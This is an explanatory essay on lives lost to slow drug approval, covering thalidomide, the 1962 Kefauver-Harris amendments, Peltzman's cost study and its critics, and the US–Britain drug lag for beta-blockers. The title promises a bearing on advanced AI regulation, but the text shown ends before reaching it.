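# Lives lost to regulatory delay: the evidence from medicines and energy, and its bearing on advanced AI

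## Drug approval and the two ways it can cost lives

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the country. It can err by approving a drug that turns out to be dangerous or useless, which harms people who take it, or by holding back a drug that works, in which case people die of the disease it would have treated. The victims of a bad drug can be identified, but people who died waiting for a good one usually never knew it existed, and critics of the agency say they lie in an "invisible graveyard". Since the 1970s, economists, doctors and campaigners have tried to count these deaths for heart drugs, AIDS drugs and vaccines. Others have applied the idea to nuclear power and, more recently, to proposals for slowing down advanced AI.

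### From laboratory to pharmacy

A company first tests a promising compound in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA a plan for the human trials, and the agency has 30 days to object. Sam Kazman describes the three phases of these trials in *Deadly Overcaution* (1990), an attack on the FDA published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against regulation. Phase 1 tests for toxic effects in fewer than 100 people, usually healthy ones. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works by giving it to some of several hundred subjects and comparing them with the rest. Phase 3 tests the drug on hundreds or thousands of people over several years to settle matters such as the best dose. Kazman put the total time for human testing at two to ten years.

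Only then does the company file its new drug application, which could run to more than 100,000 pages, and the review begins. The law gives the agency 180 days for it. In practice the average review took seven months in 1962, thirty months by 1967 and more than 32 months at the end of the 1980s, on the figures Kazman collected. Drugs for desperate cases sometimes moved much faster: AZT, the first AIDS drug, got through in 107 days. But the GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, complained in 1980 that important drugs often took almost as long as unimportant ones. (Since 1992 the agency has charged drug companies fees and worked to deadlines, and reviews have become a good deal shorter.)

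Patients wait through both the years of trials and the months of review, but the two delays have different benefits. Trials produce new knowledge about the drug. Reviewers catch mistakes once they start reading an application, but the time it spends in a queue before then produces no knowledge.

### Thalidomide and the laws of 1938 and 1962

Until 1938, Americans could buy a new drug that no official had reviewed. That changed after an untested drug killed a number of people, as a lawyer recounted to the US Supreme Court in 1973. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to show the FDA evidence that its drug was safe. The act demanded little else, according to the political scientist David Seidman in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). If the agency did not object within sixty days, the company could start selling. It did not have to prove that the drug worked, and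 it could give "investigational" drugs to doctors with almost no supervision.

Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in Germany in 1957 and later in more than 40 countries. Its American distributor applied to the FDA for approval in 1960. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence was weak and withheld clearance while she looked into reports of nerve damage. She was still waiting for better data in 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to missing or stunted limbs in babies. The known cases eventually exceeded 10,000, most of them in Europe and Australia. The company withdrew its American application, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal.

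Hooper and Henderson give a less heroic account in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (2024). They point out that Kelsey had no reason to suspect birth defects, and they repeat a former colleague's story that she had simply lost part of the file. That story is one man's recollection, and her objections to the application do not depend on it, because the application relied on testimonials and lacked a test of whether rats absorbed the drug. Their stronger point is that the delay protected Americans only because people in other countries were taking the drug in the meantime, which revealed the danger.

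The drug also did some harm in the United States. Seidman reports that the distributor sent over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of them reported as pregnant. Ten of the women given the drug this way had deformed babies (Hooper and Henderson count twelve American victims). The doctors had no legal duty to tell anyone that the drug was experimental.

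Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating the drug industry in order to bring down prices. According to an FDA oral history, most of his pricing measures were dropped from the bill, and without thalidomide there would probably have been no law. The amendments required makers to prove that a drug worked, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations", as well as that it was safe. They also gave the FDA control over human trials and generally required the subjects' consent. The FDA now had to approve a drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a drug was approved by default if the agency did not object.

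Critics have long pointed out that the efficacy requirement did not address the failure that prompted it. Thalidomide was an effective sedative that severely harmed fetuses, and the FDA already had the power to stop unsafe drugs, which Kelsey used. Hooper and Henderson go further and say that the 1962 legislation as a whole would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy. That seems too strong, since its controls on experimental drugs dealt directly with the way thalidomide had reached those 20,000 American patients.

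One argument for the efficacy requirement, independent of thalidomide, is that how much danger is tolerable in a drug depends on how much good it does. George Larrick, then the FDA's commissioner, told Congress in 1964 that he would have had to ban insulin under a dictionary meaning of "safety". A later commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, gave the example of diethylstilbestrol (DES) in a statement to a US Senate subcommittee in August 1974. Doctors prescribed this synthetic hormone to pregnant women in the 1940s and 1950s to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 a researcher found a raised rate of vaginal cancer among the daughters of women who had taken it. No safety test of the time would have caught a cancer that took 15 to 20 years to appear, but a controlled trial would have shown that DES didn't prevent miscarriages, and so would have kept it from those women.

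Schmidt added that the agency had reviewed the drugs it cleared between 1938 and 1962 and removed more than 700 products it judged ineffective. The maker of one such product line, based on citrus extracts, had submitted no well-controlled study to support its claims, but took its case to the US Supreme Court.

Hooper and Henderson think doctors can find out for themselves whether a drug works. Doctors and patients try drugs out every day, and more than one in five American outpatient prescriptions is for a use the FDA has never approved. Schmidt denied that ordinary practice could reliably show whether a drug works, and DES supports him, since doctors kept prescribing it for years without noticing that it failed. Seidman adds that patients rely on doctors and doctors rely on manufacturers, who have limited reason to volunteer bad news. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI*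 (2024) argues more broadly that companies researched how their drugs worked because they could not sell them without that research.

Proof takes a lot of work, however. When the drug maker Parke-Davis applied to sell a new expectorant in 1948, it sent in 73 pages, but its 1968 application for an anaesthetic ran to about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes. Schmidt himself had "no doubt" that an efficacy requirement would reduce the number of drugs on the market and could delay others.

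### Wrongful approval and wrongful delay

A wrongful approval, which the literature often calls a Type I error, occurs when a regulator lets a harmful or useless drug onto the market. A wrongful delay, or Type II error, occurs when it holds back or rejects a drug that does more good than harm. A regulator that cannot yet tell good drugs from bad can usually make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other.

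Suppose ten new drugs arrive in the same year. Nine of them would each prevent 100 deaths a year. The tenth would kill 500 people before anyone traced the deaths to it. One more year of trials on all ten would expose it. If the regulator approves everything now, 500 people die from the bad drug. If it orders the extra year, nobody takes the bad drug, and 900 people die for want of the good ones. Waiting has cost 400 lives on balance. But let the bad drug be one that kills 2,000, and the same wait saves 1,100. The arithmetic is trivial; the trouble is that nobody knows beforehand how many bad drugs there are or how deadly they would be. (There are formal methods for deciding how long to wait under that kind of ignorance.)

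The 900 figure rests on a rule that Gieringer (1985) states in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*: if a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, a year's delay results in 1,000 deaths. Gieringer calls this a simplifying assumption and offers it as a rough guide. Doctors' slow uptake of new drugs weakens the rule less than it might seem to, because a delay pushes back the whole pattern of use. Patients also miss out in later years, when the drug would otherwise have been in wider use. The rule overstates the deaths when patients have another treatment that works nearly as well, or when the drug saves fewer people in practice than in its trials.

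### Who gets the blame

If both errors kill, a regulator ought to weigh them equally. Critics say that the people who work at the FDA have strong reasons not to. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on the critics' website FDAReview.org, imagines a boy made ill by a new drug. Television crews film him in his hospital bed, and the blame lands on the officials who approved it. If the same boy dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents probably never hear of the drug. The page also argues that a bad drug produces complaints and lawsuits until somebody withdraws it, whereas nothing forces the correction of a wrongful delay. (DES is a reminder that the first kind of correction can take decades.)

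In the standard testimony, Schmidt told senators in 1974 that "in all our history, we are unable to find one instance" of a congressional hearing into the FDA's failure to approve a new drug. He said hearings to criticise approvals had been so frequent over ten years that the agency had not tried to count them. Seidman quotes the remark from page 207 of the US Senate's *Regulation of New Drug R. & D.* (1975), the printed record of two days of joint hearings that September. A different wording also circulates, which Kazman took from a 1983 book. In that version, Schmidt says that officials who approve a controversial drug will probably face investigation and that those who turn one down will not. Both versions make the same complaint, but they differ enough that they may come from separate occasions.

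Schmidt had a stake in the matter, since he headed an agency under criticism and was asking Congress to reduce the pressure on it. But he had also told senators that August that in difficult cases "we will knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety". Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s, described similar caution lower in the agency. He recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

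Officials also face pressure to approve drugs. In the same 1974 hearings, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told Senator Edward Kennedy that the drug industry put a thousand times more pressure on the agency than consumer groups did. Eleven FDA scientists alleged that their superiors always backed them when they recommended approval and commonly harassed them when they raised doubts. A government investigation published in 1977 found that managers had sidelined reviewers who took an adversarial view of drug companies. It did not find that industry controlled the agency; the managers themselves believed that approvals should be easier. These findings count against the view that officials always serve their own interests best by refusing approval.

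Schmidt's remark was out of date within five years. Gieringer records that Congress held hearings on slow approval in 1979, and that the FDA responded with a faster track for important drugs. The Heritage Foundation's *Regulatory Relief or Power Grab* describes reforms to speed up drugs for the desperately ill, which Vice President Dan Quayle's Council on Competitiveness produced in the early 1990s. A few years later, BioWorld covered House subcommittee hearings on whether the FDA had been bullying manufacturers. *Congressional Hearings Focus on Compassionate Use, FDA Issues* (Brennan, 2016) reports a Senate hearing at which the mother of a boy with a fatal muscle disease called on the agency to approve a drug for it. *Rethinking Innovation at FDA* (Sachs, Price and Zettler, 2024) notes that the agency has defended several disputed approvals partly on the ground that they would encourage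 innovation, which suggests that it is not afraid to approve drugs.

The blame argument is therefore too broad. Seidman described the bias as favouring victims who can be identified, as when the public will spend almost anything to rescue one trapped miner but comparatively little, per life saved, on making mines safer. Patients who know of a particular drug and can get to Washington are identifiable, and politicians listen to them. The pressure towards delay should be strongest when the patients a drug could help don't know about it.

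### What the invisible graveyard holds

The idea of an "invisible graveyard" is older than the phrase. Seidman wrote of "unidentifiable" victims in 1977, Gieringer of "largely anonymous" ones in 1985, and Kazman of "invisible" ones in 1990. The economist Walter Williams titled an October 2010 newspaper column "Invisible Victims", and Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021) reprints part of it. The blog Mind and Market (2018) credits "Prof Williams" with the phrase "the invisible graveyard". A column in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, uses it as an established term for people who died while a cure was stuck in the FDA's process. It is unclear who coined the phrase. Its users have mostly been free-market critics of the FDA.

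In its widest sense, the term "graveyard" covers everyone who dies because a product that would have saved them came late or never. This definition groups together three kinds of loss that have different causes and remedies.

Review delay is the easiest kind to measure, because it runs from the application to the decision. Kazman proposed auditing this delay for every important approval and tried it on misoprostol, a drug against the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers cause. He took the FDA's estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 deaths a year from such ulcers, assumed that the drug would prevent 94 per cent of them, and scaled the result to the nine and a half months of review, which gave 8,000 to 15,000 lives. That is a reasonable upper limit, but using it as an estimate assumes that everyone at risk would have taken the drug, which Kazman admits might never happen, and that preventing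 ulcers prevents deaths in the same proportion. Misoprostol was approved in the United States about three years after it first went on sale abroad. The review accounts for less than ten months of this gap, which is known as drug lag.

Delay from required trials is longer, and harder to attribute to the regulator. Kazman concedes that companies would do much of the testing anyway, so the rules are responsible only for the extra time they add. Shortening trials also means knowing less about the drug. A spokesman for the American Medical Association told Congress in the 1960s that long trials of a valuable drug could well lead to more deaths than precise knowledge of its side effects would prevent. Showing that this has actually happened requires studying a particular drug and estimating well what would have happened without the delay.

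*Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm (2020)* distinguishes drugs that arrive late from drugs that are never developed because testing raises their cost beyond what they would earn. Schmidt accepted this point in 1974, at least for rare diseases with few buyers. In Hooper and Henderson's article, one of them recalls advising companies to drop drugs they were developing for brain cancer, ovarian cancer and haemophilia. Companies make such decisions in private, and some of those drugs might have failed anyway. An abandoned drug has no application from which to date the loss, and it is not on sale in other countries. To count these drugs, researchers have to estimate how many there would have been under a different law, as the economist Sam Peltzman did for the 1962 amendments.

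## Peltzman's study of the 1962 drug amendments

Peltzman, who was then teaching economics at the University of California, Los Angeles, circulated his results in 1972 and published the best-known version in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1973. There he compared the money Americans stopped wasting on useless drugs because of the efficacy requirement with the benefits they lost because fewer good drugs reached them. He estimated that the losses were several times larger, and that the net effect on patients was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug purchases. He measured these effects in dollars and did not count deaths.

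### The missing drugs

Peltzman concentrated on new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. These include nearly all the important advances, since most other "new" products are new mixtures, doses or brand names. Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, because a simple before-and-after comparison would also have counted the effects of everything else that changed in the early 1960s. He assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect to sell more. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) describes the method. Peltzman related the number of new drugs to earlier growth in the market, measured by figures such as prescriptions filled outside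 hospitals and spending on doctors' services. He fitted this model to the years 1948 to 1962, then applied it to market figures for later years. It predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year, but only 16 a year appeared. *Trends* (1973), a summary in the magazine Reason, praised the model for reproducing the major changes before 1962, but this is weak evidence because Peltzman had fitted the model to those years.

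Peltzman also checked his result against Britain and found that American drug introductions fell by 54 per cent relative to British ones (Mulligan 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*). He concluded that the amendments explained the whole gap of 25 drugs a year.

The efficacy requirement was meant to keep some drugs off the market, so Peltzman had to find out how many of the missing drugs were ineffective. He reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing a drug that didn't work well. As Seidman explains, he compared the demand for new drugs soon after launch with the demand four years later, within groups of drugs for similar conditions, and found little difference. Drugs launched after 1962 kept their sales no better than earlier ones had.

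Peltzman then turned to expert ratings from hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association. These suggested that fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law. If a tenth were ineffective in both periods, the law kept out two or three ineffective drugs a year, along with more than twenty that worked. Mulligan adds that the drugs the association rated ineffective lost market share after launch, which suggests that doctors were learning.

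### From missing drugs to dollars

Peltzman valued the loss using consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what the buyer pays. Someone who would have paid $10 for a prescription and gets it for $4 is $6 better off. A demand curve shows how much people would buy at each price, so it also shows what each successive prescription is worth to them. If the first prescription is worth $10 and the value falls steadily by $1 for every further million prescriptions, people buy 6 million at a price of $4. Their surplus is the area of the triangle between the curve and the price line, which is 6 million wide and $6 high, or $18 million.

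Now suppose a law keeps some good drugs off the market and the whole curve drops by $2. People buy 4 million prescriptions, the triangle shrinks to $8 million, and the law has cost them $10 million.

The same drop could instead be a benefit, if exaggerated advertising had pushed the old curve too high and the new one shows what the drugs are really worth. In that case patients used to buy 2 million prescriptions that were worth less than the $4 they cost. The waste is the area of a smaller triangle, 2 million wide and up to $2 high, so a law that corrects the mistake saves $2 million. The economist Henry Grabowski used a diagram of this kind to explain Peltzman's method in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976).

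Demand for new drugs fell after 1962. Because Peltzman had found so few ineffective drugs, he treated most of the fall as a loss. Some good drugs had disappeared, and makers of the others could no longer promote them for uses the FDA had not approved. His annual totals, from his 1974 book, were as follows.

| Effect of the amendments | Gain or loss to consumers, $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fewer effective new drugs | loss of 300 to 400 |
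| Less money wasted on ineffective drugs | gain of under 100 |
| Higher prices for existing drugs, which faced less competition | loss of 50 |
| Net effect | loss of 250 to 350 |

The costs therefore come to $350–450 million a year, against benefits of about $100 million, for a net loss of about 6 per cent of drug sales. The price effect is the roughest of the three estimates. Peltzman estimated that drug prices rose by 0.13 per cent when new drugs' market share fell by 1 per cent, without accounting for other influences on prices.

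Peltzman left the rare extremes out of the table because he thought them too uncertain. According to Reason, he estimated that delaying a drug as valuable as streptomycin, an early treatment for tuberculosis, would cost about $1 billion. Two more years of testing might prevent a disaster like thalidomide, a benefit he valued at $100 million. He judged the first event at least as likely as the second. But on Seidman's reading, he also thought the amendments had so far neither produced significant safety benefits nor held up any extraordinary advance. If so, the loss he measured came from ordinary drugs and is a poor basis for a claim about mass deaths.

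In a 1976 profile of Peltzman, Reason's *Spotlight* put the cost of the amendments at $300–400 million a year "in terms of sickness and death", but his calculation measures neither. It values a sleeping pill and a heart drug equally if they have the same prices and sales. Gieringer doubted that sales were any guide to health, because worthless and even harmful patent medicines had once sold well. Sales can also understate a drug's benefit, since a drug that saves everyone with a rare disease may sell very little. Converting Peltzman's dollar figures into deaths would require knowing which drugs were missing and what they would have treated.

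### How much of the decline did the law cause?

Peltzman's critics mostly accepted that there were fewer new drugs but disputed the cause. Citing "A Calm Look at 'Drug Lag'" (1978) by Donald Kennedy, who was then running the FDA, Gieringer points out that the slowdown began some months before the amendments took effect and that foreign countries had a similar one. In a dissertation based partly on interviews at eight drug companies, Beckman also found that introductions were already declining, and could not detect any further effect of the amendments between 1963 and 1967.

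The decline in new drugs may have begun before the 1962 law, but this weakens Peltzman's case less than it seems to, because most of the fall came afterwards. His four-year averages were 39, 42 and 44 new chemical entities a year up to 1962, then 17 and 15. Peltzman knew about the early start, and argued that after 1962 companies introduced far fewer drugs than they previously would have for a market of that size.

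The decline in new drugs abroad is harder to explain away. Schmidt, the FDA commissioner, showed Congress that drug introductions had also dropped in Britain, France and West Germany, and argued that researchers everywhere had used up the easy discoveries. Grabowski replied that those countries had tightened their own rules after thalidomide. American companies also made around 40 per cent of British drug sales, so a law that discouraged research in the United States would have reduced the number of new drugs in Britain as well. That is a fair point, but it also weakens Peltzman's comparison with Britain, because the law would have affected both countries.

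Thalidomide itself may have made people warier of new drugs. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that doctors had become more reluctant to prescribe them and companies more reluctant to risk their reputations on them. He said the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Gieringer thought there was a good case for this view and cited the economic historian Peter Temin in support. (Temin was no defender of the FDA, and wrote in 1980 that he favoured giving people more choice than its system allowed.) A scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly suggested that advances in toxicology were another cause, since companies would have adopted the more expensive tests in their own interest.

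Peltzman's model could not separate any of these causes from the law. He predicted the number of new drugs from demand alone and attributed everything the model failed to predict to regulation. Grabowski and colleagues criticised him for this and tried to improve on his method by using Britain as a control. British companies had also experienced the thalidomide disaster and had access to the same science, but their government did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. For each country, Grabowski and colleagues divided the number of new drugs that its own industry had discovered and introduced by the industry's research spending about five years earlier. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this measure of productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain.

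They then assumed that American productivity would have declined at the British rate of about 15 per cent a year without the amendments, and calculated how much further it had actually dropped. Different versions of the calculation implied that regulation had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase in cost. The estimate is probably too low in one respect, because Britain had introduced safety reviews in 1963 and its companies also had to satisfy the FDA if they wanted American sales. It also relies on only two years of British figures from before the amendments. It gets some support from the early 1970s, when British productivity fell by more than half after the government began requiring proof of efficacy, while American productivity fell by about a quarter.

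These results can be compared only roughly with Peltzman's. If costs had been lower by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, the same research spending would have produced 29 to 37 new drugs a year instead of 16. The law would then account for between half and five-sixths of his gap of 25. If his losses shrink in the same proportion and the $100 million benefit stays the same, the losses would still exceed the benefit unless the law caused less than about 30 per cent of the gap. So Peltzman was probably wrong to attribute the whole gap to the law, but that mistake alone does not overturn his conclusion.

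Other studies also found a large effect. Gieringer reports that the economist Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, estimated in 1981 that regulation had reduced introductions of new drugs by 60 per cent, almost exactly Peltzman's figure for the 1960s. In 1977 Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, showed that companies had changed where they launched their drugs first. In 1960–62, two-thirds of the American discoveries that reached Britain had gone on sale in the United States first. By 1972–74, about two-thirds of such drugs either reached the United States after Britain or had not reached it at all.

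In a later review, *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, Danzon and Keuffel (2014) had little doubt that regulation raised the cost of new drugs, but they were uncertain how much of the increase it caused. They note that the cost of developing one drug rose from $138 million in the 1970s to $802 million in the 1990s without any major change in the formal rules.

### Were the missing drugs any good?

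The FDA's second defence was that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years and only the trivial ones had disappeared. The agency's own lists of important drugs do not support this well. Grabowski collected four of them, drawn up between 1971 and 1974. Their counts for 1959 range from 4 to 21, but all four show fewer important drugs a year in 1963–70 than in 1950–62, with declines of about 17 to 32 per cent.

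That is still much less than the 60 per cent fall in all new chemical entities. If the agency's experts were even roughly right, the missing drugs were less important on average than the ones that got through. Sales figures suggest otherwise. New drugs introduced in 1957–61 accounted for 20 per cent of drug sales at the end of that period, and those of 1967–71 for only 5.5 per cent, so their share of sales fell about as much as their number did. If companies had dropped only minor products, that share should have fallen less. Economists have tended to trust the sales figures, but medical importance matters more than sales for estimating deaths, and on that measure the loss looks considerably smaller.

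McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, criticised how Peltzman had detected ineffective drugs. He had inferred from steady total demand for new drugs that doctors had not been making costly mistakes. As Grabowski summarises their objection, some doctors who are unsure about a drug believe the advertising and prescribe the drug too much, while cautious ones prescribe it too little. As they learn, the first group prescribes less and the second prescribes more, so total demand can stay level even though both groups had been making mistakes. Peltzman may therefore have underestimated the waste that the law could prevent.

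In his reply, Peltzman seems to have accepted this in principle but denied that it biased his main result. Grabowski agreed with him about the result, arguing that if most of the earlier drugs worked and the law had more than halved the number of new ones, almost any method of valuing them would show a net loss. This argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on most of the earlier drugs having worked, and the expert ratings are better evidence of that than the demand curves.

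Another difficulty with the consumer surplus method is that it treats demand as a sign of what a product is worth to the buyer, but with prescription drugs the doctor chooses the drug and the patient pays for it and takes it. Seidman observed that a doctor who bears none of the costs may have little reason to be well informed. Peltzman therefore measured what new drugs were worth in the opinion of the doctors who prescribed them.

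Another economist, James Jondrow, had reached the opposite conclusion about the law in a 1972 dissertation. He agreed fairly closely with Peltzman about how widely Americans had used ineffective drugs before 1962, although he put a somewhat higher value on getting rid of them. But he counted mainly extra research spending among the law's costs, and left out the benefits of drugs that never appeared. That omission explains nearly all of their disagreement. Peltzman was right to include the missing drugs, even if he overestimated how many were missing because of the law.

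### Reception in Washington

The economist Milton Friedman publicised Peltzman's findings in his *Newsweek* column in January 1973 and suggested that it might be better to abolish the FDA. Within weeks Senator Gaylord Nelson opened five days of hearings, which his staff saw as a chance to refute Friedman. Seidman, who interviewed some of the staff, reports that they considered the findings worthless and "dangerous". The FDA's witnesses paid little attention to the study's details. One objected that he had no way of pricing a human life, or the harm to a baby whose limbs had failed to form. The agency could have avoided that problem by comparing numbers of deaths, but it saw no point because it denied that regulation had kept any valuable drug from Americans.

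Peltzman, who had learned of the hearings from a reporter, appeared on the last day. Nelson asked him whether he thought the market determined a drug's scientific value. Peltzman answered that he inferred the reverse, that if a drug was a real advance, people ought to be buying more of it than of the average drug. Nelson then raised a good example of the weakness in using sales to measure benefit, a drug that doctors prescribed constantly but, according to most experts, should hardly have used at all.

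Nelson also demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that was available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but refused to produce a list. He said he was no pharmacologist, and that his results depended just as much on drugs that nobody had developed anywhere. Nelson replied that in that case the study was "totally useless". Peltzman had the stronger argument, since nobody can name a drug that was never invented, but he could not tell a politician which patients had suffered.

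FDA officials were no more receptive. One told Seidman that "an economic analysis is kind of ridiculous". An economist working for a government panel on drug regulation thought it was impossible to reach a firm judgement about the amendments' overall effect on consumers from the available evidence.

The White House received the study much more favorably. The President's annual economic report cited it in 1975 as evidence that existing laws imposed significant costs, and the 1987 and 1989 reports mentioned it again. Mulligan traces its influence through later research on FDA review times to the deregulation efforts of the George W. Bush and Trump administrations. Congress has kept the efficacy requirement throughout.

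Some academics still disagree with Peltzman. A 2016 conference paper, *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, argues that he misjudged what an unregulated market would look like. Good trials are expensive, and without a regulator to require them, companies that ran cheap, poor trials would drive out more careful competitors. Doctors would then have less evidence to learn from than they did before the amendments, when the FDA at least reviewed safety.

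### A test with generic drugs

In the published version of his paper, Mulligan (2022) looked for a case in which economists could measure the cost of keeping products off the market without guessing how many of them worked. He chose generics, the cheap copies that other companies may sell once a drug's patent has expired. The FDA has already approved the original drug as safe and effective, and doctors have years of experience with it, so a rule that keeps copies out protects patients from very little apart from bad manufacturing.

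Even so, in 2015 the FDA had thousands of generic applications waiting and took a median of 42 months to approve one. More than a fifth of the markets with a generic had only one. That was expensive for patients, because a single generic typically sold for 6 per cent less than the branded drug, while two generics brought the discount to 48 per cent and three to 56 per cent.

In 2017 the FDA's new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, made competition a priority, and Congress told the agency to move faster on drugs with few competitors. The FDA approved 1,754 generics in Gottlieb's two years, compared with 1,286 in the two years before. Inflation-adjusted retail drug prices had risen by 3.7 per cent in the earlier period, but fell by 1.5 per cent under Gottlieb and by a further 5.1 per cent in the next two years. Mulligan calculated that easier entry for generics discourages companies from inventing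 new drugs, because they expect to lose sales sooner, but that consumers gain more from the competition than they lose from the reduced innovation.

Falling enrolment in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, may also have lowered prices during Gottlieb's term, since earlier research had linked higher enrolment to higher drug prices. But enrolment then rose sharply while prices kept falling, which counts against that explanation. The generics case is good evidence that a slow regulator can cost patients a great deal of money. It cannot settle the argument over the 1962 law, because it doesn't involve the question of whether new drugs work, and patients could usually still get the branded version at a higher price.

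## Beta-blockers and the first counts of lives lost to slow approval

When Senator Nelson asked Peltzman to name the drugs that Americans were missing, William Wardell and Louis Lasagna, pharmacologists at the University of Rochester in New York State, already had a list. They had gone through new medicines one at a time, noting when each went on sale in Britain and when, if ever, it reached the United States. Wardell presented the results at a congress in San Francisco in July 1972 and called the gap the "drug lag". Because the list gave names and dates, where Peltzman had only a statistical estimate, anyone who knew how many deaths a drug prevented could work out how many people had died for lack of it.

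### How far behind was the United States?

Regulators have some reason to be cautious. Wardell (1978) pointed out in *Controls of Drug Utilization* that a newly approved drug can go almost overnight from a few hundred trial subjects to several million patients. A country that waits can also learn from what happens to patients elsewhere, as the United States did with thalidomide. Wardell and Lasagna wanted to know how long the United States waited, and for which drugs. They compared it with Britain because medical standards there were similar and British companies also developed many new drugs.

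According to figures in Kazman's article for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, drugs that eventually reached both Britain and the United States arrived on average six months earlier in the United States in 1962–65, but fifteen months earlier in Britain in 1966–71. In nine fields of medicine, Wardell counted 72 drugs that went on sale only in Britain from 1962 to 1971, and 21 only in the United States. For 1972 to 1976 the figures were 43 and 14. He thought the difference in the treatment available to patients had narrowed considerably by then, and he gave the FDA some of the credit.

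Donald Kennedy, then the FDA's commissioner, argued in 1978 that drugs reach different countries at different times, so every country lags behind others for some drugs. Wardell replied by using Kennedy's own figures for 1976 to compare countries in pairs. Companies had introduced 18 drugs in Britain but not in the United States, and 7 in the United States but not in Britain. The corresponding figures were 27 and 11 for France, and 32 and 9 for West Germany. Only Japan lagged behind the United States by this measure.

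Kennedy's own head of drugs, Richard Crout, had admitted to the Senate in 1974 that the lag existed. He described it as a consequence of high standards and said that none of the missing drugs was an important advance. But he also confirmed that the agency had approved no new heart or circulation drugs between 1967 and 1972. Heart disease was the country's leading cause of death, so his reassurance was hard to accept.

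*FDA Drug Approval* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined the FDA's part in the delay by following the 132 applications that companies filed in 1975. By May 1979 the FDA had approved 69 of them, after an average of 20 months, and only one within the six months the law allowed. The companies' slowness in answering questions accounted for 3 of the 20 months.

The auditors also compared approval times for 14 important drugs. Britain took an average of 5 months, Switzerland 12, Canada 16, Norway 17, the United States 23 and Sweden 28. The department that oversaw the FDA objected that the sample favoured drugs which other countries had approved first. This is partly right, because the auditors took every important drug that the FDA had approved between July 1975 and February 1978 and that Europeans had approved too, so they would have missed a drug that the FDA had approved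 promptly and Europe had not yet approved. But this doesn't explain why the FDA could take several times as long as Britain to approve the same drug.

Two of the 14 drugs show that the regulator does not always cause the lag. The makers of prazosin, for high blood pressure, applied in the United States in February 1973 and in Britain two months later. Britain approved it that October, while the FDA took until June 1976. Somatotropin, a growth hormone, reached American children five years after Swedish ones, but the FDA spent only 15 months on the application, so most of the delay came before anyone applied for approval there.

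The FDA then sped up a little. Important drugs that companies submitted in 1979 and 1980 went through review 36 per cent faster than those submitted in 1976 and 1977, according to GAO's *Results Encouraging but Progress Slow*. But the US still lagged behind Britain. Kazman reports that of the 204 new drugs introduced in the US between 1977 and 1987, 114 had already been on sale in Britain, for more than five years on average.

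The lag has since disappeared. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, which is critical of the agency, dates it from about 1970 to 1993. In 2024 the FDA took a median of 356 days to approve a new drug and the European Medicines Agency took 430, according to *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2025). Companies also tend to apply in the United States first, and apply to the European agency a median of 49 days later. Half of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2025 had not yet been approved in any other country, according to RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025*.

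The European drug industry now complains of a lag of its own. Its federation counted 253 new drugs approved by the FDA in 2021–25 and 231 by the European agency, in EFPIA's *Regulatory approval assessments in the EU and comparator countries* (2026). Of 258 drugs that the FDA had approved since 2021, Europe had approved 159 by this spring, on a separate EFPIA count. (That count starts from American approvals, so it was bound to flatter the United States.)

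One of the earliest estimates of deaths from the drug lag concerned nitrazepam, a sleeping pill that went on sale in Britain in 1966 and was much less deadly than the ones Americans were taking. Wardell calculated that its absence from the United States over the next five years might have led to more than 3,700 deaths, and Peltzman repeated the figure in his 1974 book, according to Henninger's *Drug Lag*. Henninger writes that the FDA cleared the drug in 1971, but Wardell was still complaining of its absence in 1979, in *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* The estimate assumes that people who died from other sedatives would have been taking nitrazepam instead. It attracted much less attention than later claims about heart drugs.

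### Beta-blockers, date by date

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure by blocking the effects of adrenaline. Propranolol, the first widely used beta-blocker, went on sale in Britain in 1965. The FDA approved it in November 1967, but only for limited purposes. Britain allowed its use for high blood pressure in February 1969, and the FDA did so about seven years later, in May 1976. Wardell puts the lag for angina, the chest pain of heart disease, at about seven years too. By the end of 1976, British doctors could prescribe eight newer beta-blockers, none of which were on sale in the United States.

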